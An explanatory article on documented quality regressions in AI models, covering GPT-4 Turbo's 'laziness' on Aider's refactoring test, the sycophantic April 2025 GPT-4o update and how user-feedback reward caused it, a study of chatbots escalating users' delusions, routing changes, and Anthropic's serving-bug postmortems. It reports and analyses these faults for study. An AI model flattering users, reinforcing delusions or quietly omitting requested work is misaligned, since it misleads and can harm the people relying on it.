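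Ordinary coding benchmarks were unlikely to detect this laziness. Gauthier noticed that GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of his 133 exercises, the ones with the most code. HumanEval's problems are also short, so a model could gain 18 points there and still frustrate people who worked with long files.

Gauthier therefore built the test described in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* to provoke the habit. He searched nine popular open-source projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class) and found 89 that a programmer could move out of the class with little more than cut and paste. The model has to move each method without leaving anything out. A program then checks that the file is still valid Python, that the new function exists and is about as long as the old method, and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount. Gauthier says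 this is a basic check that doesn't prove the code works.

The results depended heavily on the format Aider asked the model to use for its changes. In the older format, the model writes the lines to find and the lines to replace them with. A unified diff, the format used by the version-control program Git, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign.

| Share of the 89 tasks completed | Older format | Unified diff |
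|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November | 20% | 61% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score tripled when only the format changed, so it could copy out a long method. Gauthier guesses that a diff looks like input for a program rather than a message to a person, which makes the model less likely to leave informal notes. He also tried some popular prompting tricks, including telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. These lowered the scores in both formats.

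These figures don't show that GPT-4 Turbo was much lazier than the model it replaced. The June version also did badly in the older format, and it could not have scored above 72% because 28% of the files were too long for its context window. On the files it could read, it completed about four in five tasks with unified diffs. That may well have been better than GPT-4 Turbo, although the long files were perhaps also the hard ones.

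The score also doesn't measure laziness alone. In the older format, GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12, so most of its failures must have had other causes or involved missing code without such a comment.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in January 2024, when it released gpt-4-0125-preview. It said the new snapshot was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" and would complete tasks like code generation more thoroughly. As before, OpenAI published no measurements of this.

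Gauthier ran his test at once and came to the opposite conclusion, which he put in the title of Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. With unified diffs, the January model did worse than the November one. With the older format it did better, though still not as well as either model did with diffs. The numbers for unified diffs are in a table that Gauthier, in *Refactoring leaderboard*, kept up to date until April 2025:

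| GPT-4 Turbo snapshot | Tasks completed | Tasks with correctly formatted edits |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| April 2024 | 34.1% | 30.7% |

The January model produced correctly formatted edits more often than its predecessor but completed 15 fewer tasks, so formatting errors can't explain the decline. The November snapshot scored 50.6% here, but Gauthier first published 61% for the same snapshot and format, a difference of about nine tasks. The January snapshot was probably worse at this particular job, but by how much is uncertain. OpenAI's claim may still have been true for many customers, since the model improved in the older format and few of them asked for code in unified diffs.

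The stable version of GPT-4 Turbo, which could also read images, followed in April 2024. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored higher than the January preview on every benchmark. Its score rose from 41.4 to 49.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 64.5 to 73.4 on MATH, with smaller gains on MMLU, HumanEval, MGSM and DROP.

Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reported that the new model scored 62% on 133 coding exercises, the lowest of any GPT-4 model. The others scored 63–66%, however, and Gauthier thought the difference from gpt-4-0613 was probably not statistically significant. On the refactoring tasks, the new model scored 34%. He called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo "by a significant margin", but in his later table the January snapshot is level with it. Both scored well below the November preview, which Aider was able to keep as its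 default because OpenAI had left it running.

OpenAI's next main model, GPT-4o, did not have this weakness. It scored 62.9% on the same 89 tasks using the older edit format, compared with 21.4% for the April version of GPT-4 Turbo.

### GPT-4o in November 2024

On 20 November 2024 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and released a new API snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. In its release notes, OpenAI said the model's writing would be "more natural, audience-aware, and tailored to improve relevance and readability". It also said the model would work better with uploaded files and give more thorough responses, but made no claim about mathematics or science.

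That August, after an earlier GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, OpenAI had written that it would like to say exactly how the model's responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate this was still a research problem.

The day after the November release, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on commercial models, reported that the new version was "consistently" scoring well below the August one. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reports that the company's overall quality index for GPT-4o fell from 77 to 71, the same score as GPT-4o mini, a much smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI's own table later showed a decline too, though the research organisation Epoch AI found very little decline.

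| Test | Tester | August 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis | 51 | 39 |
| GPQA | OpenAI | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 49 | 48 |
| MATH | Artificial Analysis | 78 | 69 |
| MATH | OpenAI | 75.9 | 68.5 |
| MATH, hardest level only | Epoch AI | 53 | 50 |
| MMLU | OpenAI | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | OpenAI | 40.1 | 38.8 |
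| HumanEval | OpenAI | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| MGSM | OpenAI | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| DROP | OpenAI | 79.8 | 81.5 |

The mathematics result is fairly solid, because two testers, including the company selling the model, found a fall of seven to nine points and Epoch AI found a smaller one. The science result is less certain, because GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has only 198 questions. One point is about two questions, and chance alone can move a score by several points, so the three testers' falls of 12, 7 and 1 points might all reflect the same modest decline. Epoch AI's overall score is slightly higher for the November model (129, in *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*) than for the August model (127, in *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*).

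Artificial Analysis concluded from the lower scores and a jump in speed that the November model was "likely" a smaller one. The new version was producing about 180 tokens a second, compared with around 80 for the August one. OpenAI's models were often fast on launch day, probably because the company set aside extra capacity, but Artificial Analysis had never seen the speed double.

OpenAI's table helps check that guess. It includes SimpleQA, a test of recall for obscure facts, which small models do badly on. GPT-4o mini scored 9.5, while the August version of GPT-4o scored 40.1. GPT-4.1 and its mini version later showed a similar gap, 41.6 against 16.8. The November version of GPT-4o scored 38.8, so it had kept nearly all of its predecessor's factual knowledge. It can't have been close to GPT-4o mini in size, even though it did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on MATH. It could still have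 been somewhat smaller than its predecessor, or it could have been a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained further on writing, making it worse at mathematics, and then served on faster machines, but the public evidence doesn't settle which.

OpenAI entered the update in Chatbot Arena a week early under the name "anonymous-chatbot", and users' votes moved it into first place, ahead of the previous leader, one of Google's models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a major 'creativity' upgrade*. Chatbot Arena's operators called it a "remarkable improvement" on earlier versions in coding and mathematics as well as creative writing.

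So voters rated the November version better at mathematics even though it scored lower on MATH. Both results can be right, because MATH consists of competition problems with one correct answer, whereas a visitor to the site may ask something much easier and choose the clearer explanation. The November version may well have been the better model for someone who wanted help with homework. A developer whose software passed hard calculations to GPT-4o had more reason to follow Artificial Analysis, which pointed out that the price hadn't dropped and advised against moving from the August version "without careful testing".

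That advice was practical because Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* lists two API names for the new model, a dated snapshot and the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. Developers who used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 stayed on the August version without doing anything, and Aider could still test it on 30 December. ChatGPT users could not choose to stay on the August version.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT again on 29 January 2025 and called it "a smarter model across the board". It reported gains on GPQA, MATH and MMLU. In OpenAI's table, the November snapshot scored lower than the August one on all three. The note on the January update gave no scores, so users could not tell whether the model had surpassed its August level or only returned to it.

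### Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 (gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25) and a second in May (gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06). When the May version came out, Google began using it to answer API requests for the March version.

Aider had tested the March preview on 12 April, while its name still led to the original model, and it tested the May preview on 7 May. By then it was using a newer and harder set of 225 coding exercises, again with two tries at each. These are the results that Aider published:

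| | March preview | May preview |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first try | 92 (40.9%) | 82 (36.4%) |
| Solved after the second try | 164 (72.9%) | 173 (76.9%) |
| Exercises with badly formatted edits | 17 | 6 |
| Average time per exercise | 45 seconds | 165 seconds |

The May model did worse in the first row and better in the second, so quoting only one row could support either conclusion. With 225 exercises and one run of each model, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Aider had also changed a little between the two dates.

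The May model seems to have been better at repairing its mistakes. It fixed 91 of the 143 exercises it had failed at first (64%), while the March model fixed 72 of 133 (54%). Part of this gain may come from better formatting, since 11 fewer exercises had edits that Aider couldn't read properly. The May version was probably a small improvement for programmers who let the tool run the tests and try again, but not for those who used its first answer.

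The clearest change was in speed. The May model took more than three and a half times as long per exercise, perhaps because it reasoned for longer or because Google's machines were busy that day. The delay alone could have broken an application that had to respond within a minute.

### Moving a dated name

People who use an alias have agreed to let the model change. OpenAI created the alias gpt-4-turbo-preview in January 2024 for customers "who want to be automatically upgraded", and it gave users of gpt-3.5-turbo notice before moving that alias. Developers pick a dated name to keep the model from changing. If the provider points that name at another model, it causes several problems that an alias update doesn't.

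The most awkward consequence is that developers can no longer compare the two versions directly. A developer who suspects that the May version of a model is worse than the March version will send the same questions to both names. If both names lead to the May version, the scores will differ only by chance, and the developer will conclude, without having tested the March version, that the upgrade did no harm. An error message would at least reveal the problem.

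Old results become unreliable too. Testers know that an alias can be switched to a different model, and careful ones record when they used it. Aider's table has two entries for chatgpt-4o-latest, one marked 15 February 2025 with a score of 27.1% and one marked 29 March with 45.3%, so readers can see that they may be different models. Gauthier's refactoring table lists "gpt-4o" at 62.9% and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at 49.4%, and the first name alone doesn't identify the snapshot he tested. With a dated name, hardly anyone thinks to record the day of the test, because the date in the name is supposed to make that unnecessary. Once that name points to a different model, two laboratories can publish different scores for "the March preview" and both be correct.

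Developers also can't return to an old model if the provider sends requests for its name to a new one. If OpenAI had done this, Aider could not have stayed on the November version of GPT-4 Turbo after two newer versions did worse on its tasks, and customers could not have followed Artificial Analysis's advice to remain on the August version of GPT-4o.

Redirecting an old model's name to a newer model keeps applications working when the provider needs the old model's machines. Many customers would prefer a slightly different model to no answer at all, and the "preview" label indicates that a model won't last. But OpenAI's first GPT-4 Turbo was also a preview, and it remained available alongside its successors for months. An error message would have forced Gemini developers to choose a new model on a particular day, and they would have known from then on which one they were using.

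## ChatGPT since 2025: one product name, changing models

Developers who use a dated API name can complain when the provider points it to a different model, but people who use ChatGPT in a browser or on a phone have no dated name to choose. They can't select last month's version, so they can compare it with today's only if they saved its answers.

The app also adds layers that outsiders can't see. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the hidden instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's earlier chats, so the same model may give two people different answers to the same question. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans and normally GPT-6 Sol for other subscribers. Routing can also switch models for a single message within a conversation.

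### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In the release note, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". By Sunday, OpenAI knew something had gone wrong. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

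OpenAI gave its main account a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The last stage of training such an update is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

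OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a simple weighted sum shows what can go wrong:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If user feedback has a weight *w* of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.58. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

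OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

Before the launch, OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality "generally looked good", and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, yet the release process had no test for it. The company launched the model because of the good results, despite some testers' unease.

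The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on the ratings produces more flattery, and the trial then counts it as an improvement. The mathematics and coding tests didn't have this problem, but a model can solve an equation correctly and still praise a bad plan. An update could therefore improve on every measure OpenAI used to approve it and still get worse at giving honest advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up before it leads them to a bad decision.

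Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions helped quickly, which suggests that the update had mainly changed the model's behaviour, not its capability. OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for sycophancy, so its accounts don't show how much it increased.

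OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to block launches over problems with behaviour even when user trials looked good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Five weeks later, it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, within days of deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. Despite the promise to announce known limitations, the release notes for GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March list only improvements.

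### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, calling it "our best AI system yet", and made it ChatGPT's default. The name covered several models. The system card, a safety report published with the launch, lists a fast model (gpt-5-main) as the successor to GPT-4o and a slower reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) as the successor to o3. Each had a mini version that took over when a user reached a usage limit. A router chose between the fast and reasoning models based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data including users' preferences, their manual switches between models and the measured correctness of answers.

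In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Sam Altman wrote that the router had failed for part of the first day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber." He promised to change how the router selected models and to show users more clearly which model was answering.

A router fault can lower the product's accuracy even when the models' weights haven't changed. Suppose the reasoning model gets 80% of a set of questions right and the fast model gets 50%. If the router sends 40% of the questions to the reasoning model, the product scores 62%. If the router breaks and sends everything to the fast model, the product scores 50%. To users, this looks the same as a weaker model. Developers could request the reasoning model directly through the API, so a broken router in the app shouldn't have affected them.

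OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT on launch day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the removal was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's team took questions on Reddit. A day after the launch, Altman said Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

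This is hard to call a regression in the usual sense. OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 less sycophantic, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing. Some users may have missed the trait OpenAI wanted to reduce. Others had lost a tool that suited their writing, and better mathematics scores didn't make up for that.

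OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and most users couldn't select it.

After criticism of the router, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that some people suspected the router existed to send expensive questions to cheaper models. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to reasoning and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats this as a way to save money. OpenAI listed the change in its release notes, but users who hadn't read them could have found that ChatGPT had become worse at hard questions in the same week it got a newer model.

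### Sensitive conversations

In late September 2025, some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found that a different model was answering some of their messages. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, users discovered this from technical data showing an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley of OpenAI responded that the switching happened per message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

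OpenAI had announced at the start of the month that it would route conversations showing "acute distress". The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description, "sensitive and emotional topics", was much broader. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* complained of "silent overrides" and said adults should be able to choose their model.

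OpenAI had a reasonable case for routing. A person in crisis may need a more careful model, and after April the company had good reason not to rely on GPT-4o for this. But a novelist writing a scene about grief could also trigger the switch and find the style changed halfway through a chapter. Telling users about a switch only when they ask is poor disclosure, because those who don't suspect one won't ask.

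On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress and began routing their conversations to it instead of to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses by 65–80%.

### The same API name in August and October

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to people who seem to be slipping into delusions or conspiracy theories. They used 14 opening messages, including one from someone who had slept two hours and believed lifts were stopping at whichever floor they thought of. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, instructed to be trusting and easily led.

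The researchers ran all 14 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56. In the app, research assistants pasted in every message by hand, using new accounts and temporary chats so that ChatGPT's memory couldn't carry anything over. For the API, the researchers used the aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI offers to developers who want the models that ChatGPT uses.

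Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, calming the user down, moving to a safer topic and suggesting outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several. With *s* as the total strength in a reply, the score is the average over *T* = 20 turns and *C* = 14 conversations:

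$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{C\,T}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{c,t}$$

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour (standard error) | Helpful behaviour (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

In the app, GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of GPT-4o's. The sycophancy score fell by only about half, from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. This supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, though considerable sycophancy remained.

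GPT-4o did less harm in the app than through the API and suggested outside help about 40 times as often, so an API test would have given a misleading picture of the app. One possible reason for the gap is the safety router, which could pass such conversations to GPT-5 in the app but apparently not in the API. GPT-5 seemed slightly worse in the app than through the API, but with only 14 conversations in each group, chance could explain the difference.

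The averages also don't show how the models' behavior changed during a conversation. In the app, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help at first, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh turn. A test of four or five messages would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was.

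Kirgis and colleagues then compared their API results from early October with results from mid-August. The August results came from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had adapted. Its creator, Sam Paech, was on the team. They kept only the 14 opening messages that both tests shared and used GPT-5 to grade both sets. GPT-4o's scores were about the same in both months. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but in October helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor.

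GPT-4o's scores stayed steady, so a difference between the two tests is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders found a much smaller ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour in GPT-5's October replies, about 2.6 to 1, than the automatic grader did.

The paper does not identify a cause, but the 3 October update is a likely one. The alias gpt-5-chat-latest points to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI had just trained that model to handle this kind of conversation better. If the update was the cause, the reversal was an improvement that OpenAI had announced, and the alias worked as intended, but anyone who relied on the August results in October would have been badly misinformed.

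Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that changes like this make safety testing "practically for naught", since they found the change by repeating a dated test. A smaller change would have been much harder to find. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that neither this study nor similar ones state how small a change they could detect. With 14 conversations, the study could not have distinguished a one-third rise or fall in GPT-5's harmful behaviour from noise.

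### Complaints about the Codex coding agent

OpenAI reused the name of its 2021 Codex models for a different product, a coding agent that edits a user's files and runs commands. In the autumn of 2025, a growing number of users complained that the agent was performing badly. The complaints began around 15 September, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. Anthropic had recently traced similar complaints about Claude to specific bugs, but OpenAI's investigators found no single large cause for the complaints about Codex.

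Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes what the Codex team did. They moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off. They also improved the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the machine that had produced it. These were their main findings:

| What the team examined | What they found |
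|---|---|
| Hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which they removed |
| Compaction (replacing a long conversation with a summary) | Results got worse each time it happened in a session, and more sessions were using it |
| File edits | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again |
| Sampling code | A bug could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions |
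| Format of requests | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |
| Two months of changes to the prompts | No decline |
| Versions of the Codex program since 0.40 | No decline, and about 10% fewer tokens after an improvement in version 0.45 |

Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which performed better with simple setups in OpenAI's tests. Many of the complaints could therefore have been justified even if the model's weights never changed. But OpenAI was investigating its own product and published its conclusions without the underlying scores, so outsiders couldn't check how small the "slight" hardware problem was.

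The investigation also missed a fault that Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to a security change OpenAI had shipped on 1 October in version 0.43. The change altered the environment variables (settings inherited from the user's system) of programs that Codex ran. The affected software switched to another way of working without showing an error, which could make it slow. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI had a fix the next day.

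OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one. The fault appeared only in released copies of the program with certain system setups, so it would not have shown up on test machines configured differently. For the same reason, it can explain only some of the complaints.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 with automatic monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the system sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks, and that the company expected this to affect very little traffic. On 12 February a user noticed that Codex had suddenly slowed down and felt different. The user turned on logging, which showed that gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 was answering, and posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). According to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum,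 the company planned to notify people of such switches but hadn't yet added the notices. The model name in the log proved that this user had noticed a real change, whereas Peter Welinder had suggested in 2023 that heavy users were only noticing old faults.

### ChatGPT in 2026

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at the Light and Standard settings, because it had found that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February and described both changes in a release note with that date. It didn't say how large the reduction was or whether answers had got worse. The deliberate reduction carries a risk familiar from April 2025, because users notice at once that an answer is faster but may never notice a mistake in it.

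OpenAI has also admitted that GPT-5.2 writes worse than an older model. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told Altman that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had focused on coding and reasoning instead. He gave no test results, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.2 could have written as well with better prompts.

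OpenAI has become more careful about removing old models from the app. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that when GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. This let them compare the two models' answers to the same questions, which free users could not do. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers shorter and easier to read, but kept the name. Someone who compared the two models in early May and again in June would therefore have tested two different versions of GPT-5.5 Instant.

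## Claude in 2025 and 2026: worse output from an unchanged model

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of why users of its Claude models were getting worse answers. In both cases the model's weights had not changed. The faults were in the serving stack in 2025 and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2026.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It also sells the models through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own software, so a fault can affect some customers and not others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three overlapping faults.

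| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 16 September, later on Bedrock | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Error in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to 4 September | Not published |
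| | Possibly Opus 3 | Late August to 12 September | Not published |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens at once. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. Few requests were affected until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its machines sent many more to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later. The share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18% on Bedrock and was less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

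The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's first public notice about Opus 4.1, and the dates in it match those of this fault. Anthropic said there that the problem lasted 56.5 hours and was caused by an update to the software that runs the model. Willison thought the notice worth recording because complaints that a model has got worse so often turn out to be unfounded.

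### How the likeliest token went missing

The third fault was in the sampling code. Claude uses a method called top-p sampling, which rules out very unlikely tokens before making a random choice. The code sorts the possible tokens by probability, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the largest, and keeps the first *k* of them, where

$$k = \min\left\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{(i)} \ge \tau\right\}$$

The threshold τ is typically 0.99 or 0.999. The code then draws one of the tokens it kept, in proportion to their probabilities.

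Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.90 and two wrong ones have 0.06 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.99, the code keeps all three, and the model picks the right token 90% of the time. If a bug drops the top token, the model always picks a wrong one, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, even though its weights still give the right token the highest probability.

Anthropic had found a similar problem in December 2024. Its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose that token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into the chip's instructions) converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Steps running at different precision could then rank different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic added a workaround.

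In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Any errors were supposed to affect only tokens at the bottom of the list, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

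The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which it says was no longer as slow as it had once been. The fix may slightly change which borderline tokens stay in the list, so Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their top-p setting.

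### Why the tests missed them

Before it releases a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model by hand, and sends the change to a small group of users first. None of this caught the three faults. Simple arithmetic explains part of the failure. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of requests and lowers the score on those requests by *d* points, the average score falls by

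$$\Delta = f \times d$$

Anthropic didn't publish how far scores fell on the affected requests. If, for example, they fell by 20 points, the average would have dropped by 0.16 points when the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when it affected 16%. On a 500-question benchmark where the model gets 70% right, two runs of the same model typically differ by two or three points by chance, so even the drop in the worst hour could have been mistaken for noise.

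A benchmark that runs on a company's test machines also can't detect a fault in how live traffic reaches its servers. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made the problems harder to detect. An agent that writes a stray character into a program may see the error message and correct it. The test then records a pass, even though a user would have a slower and messier session. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they often couldn't look at the bad answers users reported.

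Users' reports didn't point to one cause either, because accurate reports could contradict one another. On 27 August, someone using Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's API might have seen Thai characters, while someone using the same model through Bedrock had none of the three faults. A Haiku 3.5 user might have noticed odd word choices. By 30 August the Opus 4.1 problem was over, but Sonnet 4 was getting worse.

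The routing made this more confusing because it was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. One programmer could therefore get poor output repeatedly while a colleague using the same model for the same kind of work noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, although the share of requests misrouted was far lower for most of the period. Heavy use makes this possible, since a person who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted if 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random.

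Anthropic says the early reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints, and that it opened an investigation only in late August. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it was still identifying affected models on 12 September, when it added Opus 3 ten minutes before announcing that it had found the causes.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

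The second wave of complaints was about Claude Code, an agent that wraps the model in software often called a harness. The harness supplies a system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
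|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, but not the API. Someone testing Opus 4.6 through the API in March would therefore have found nothing wrong with the model, even though these products were producing worse output.

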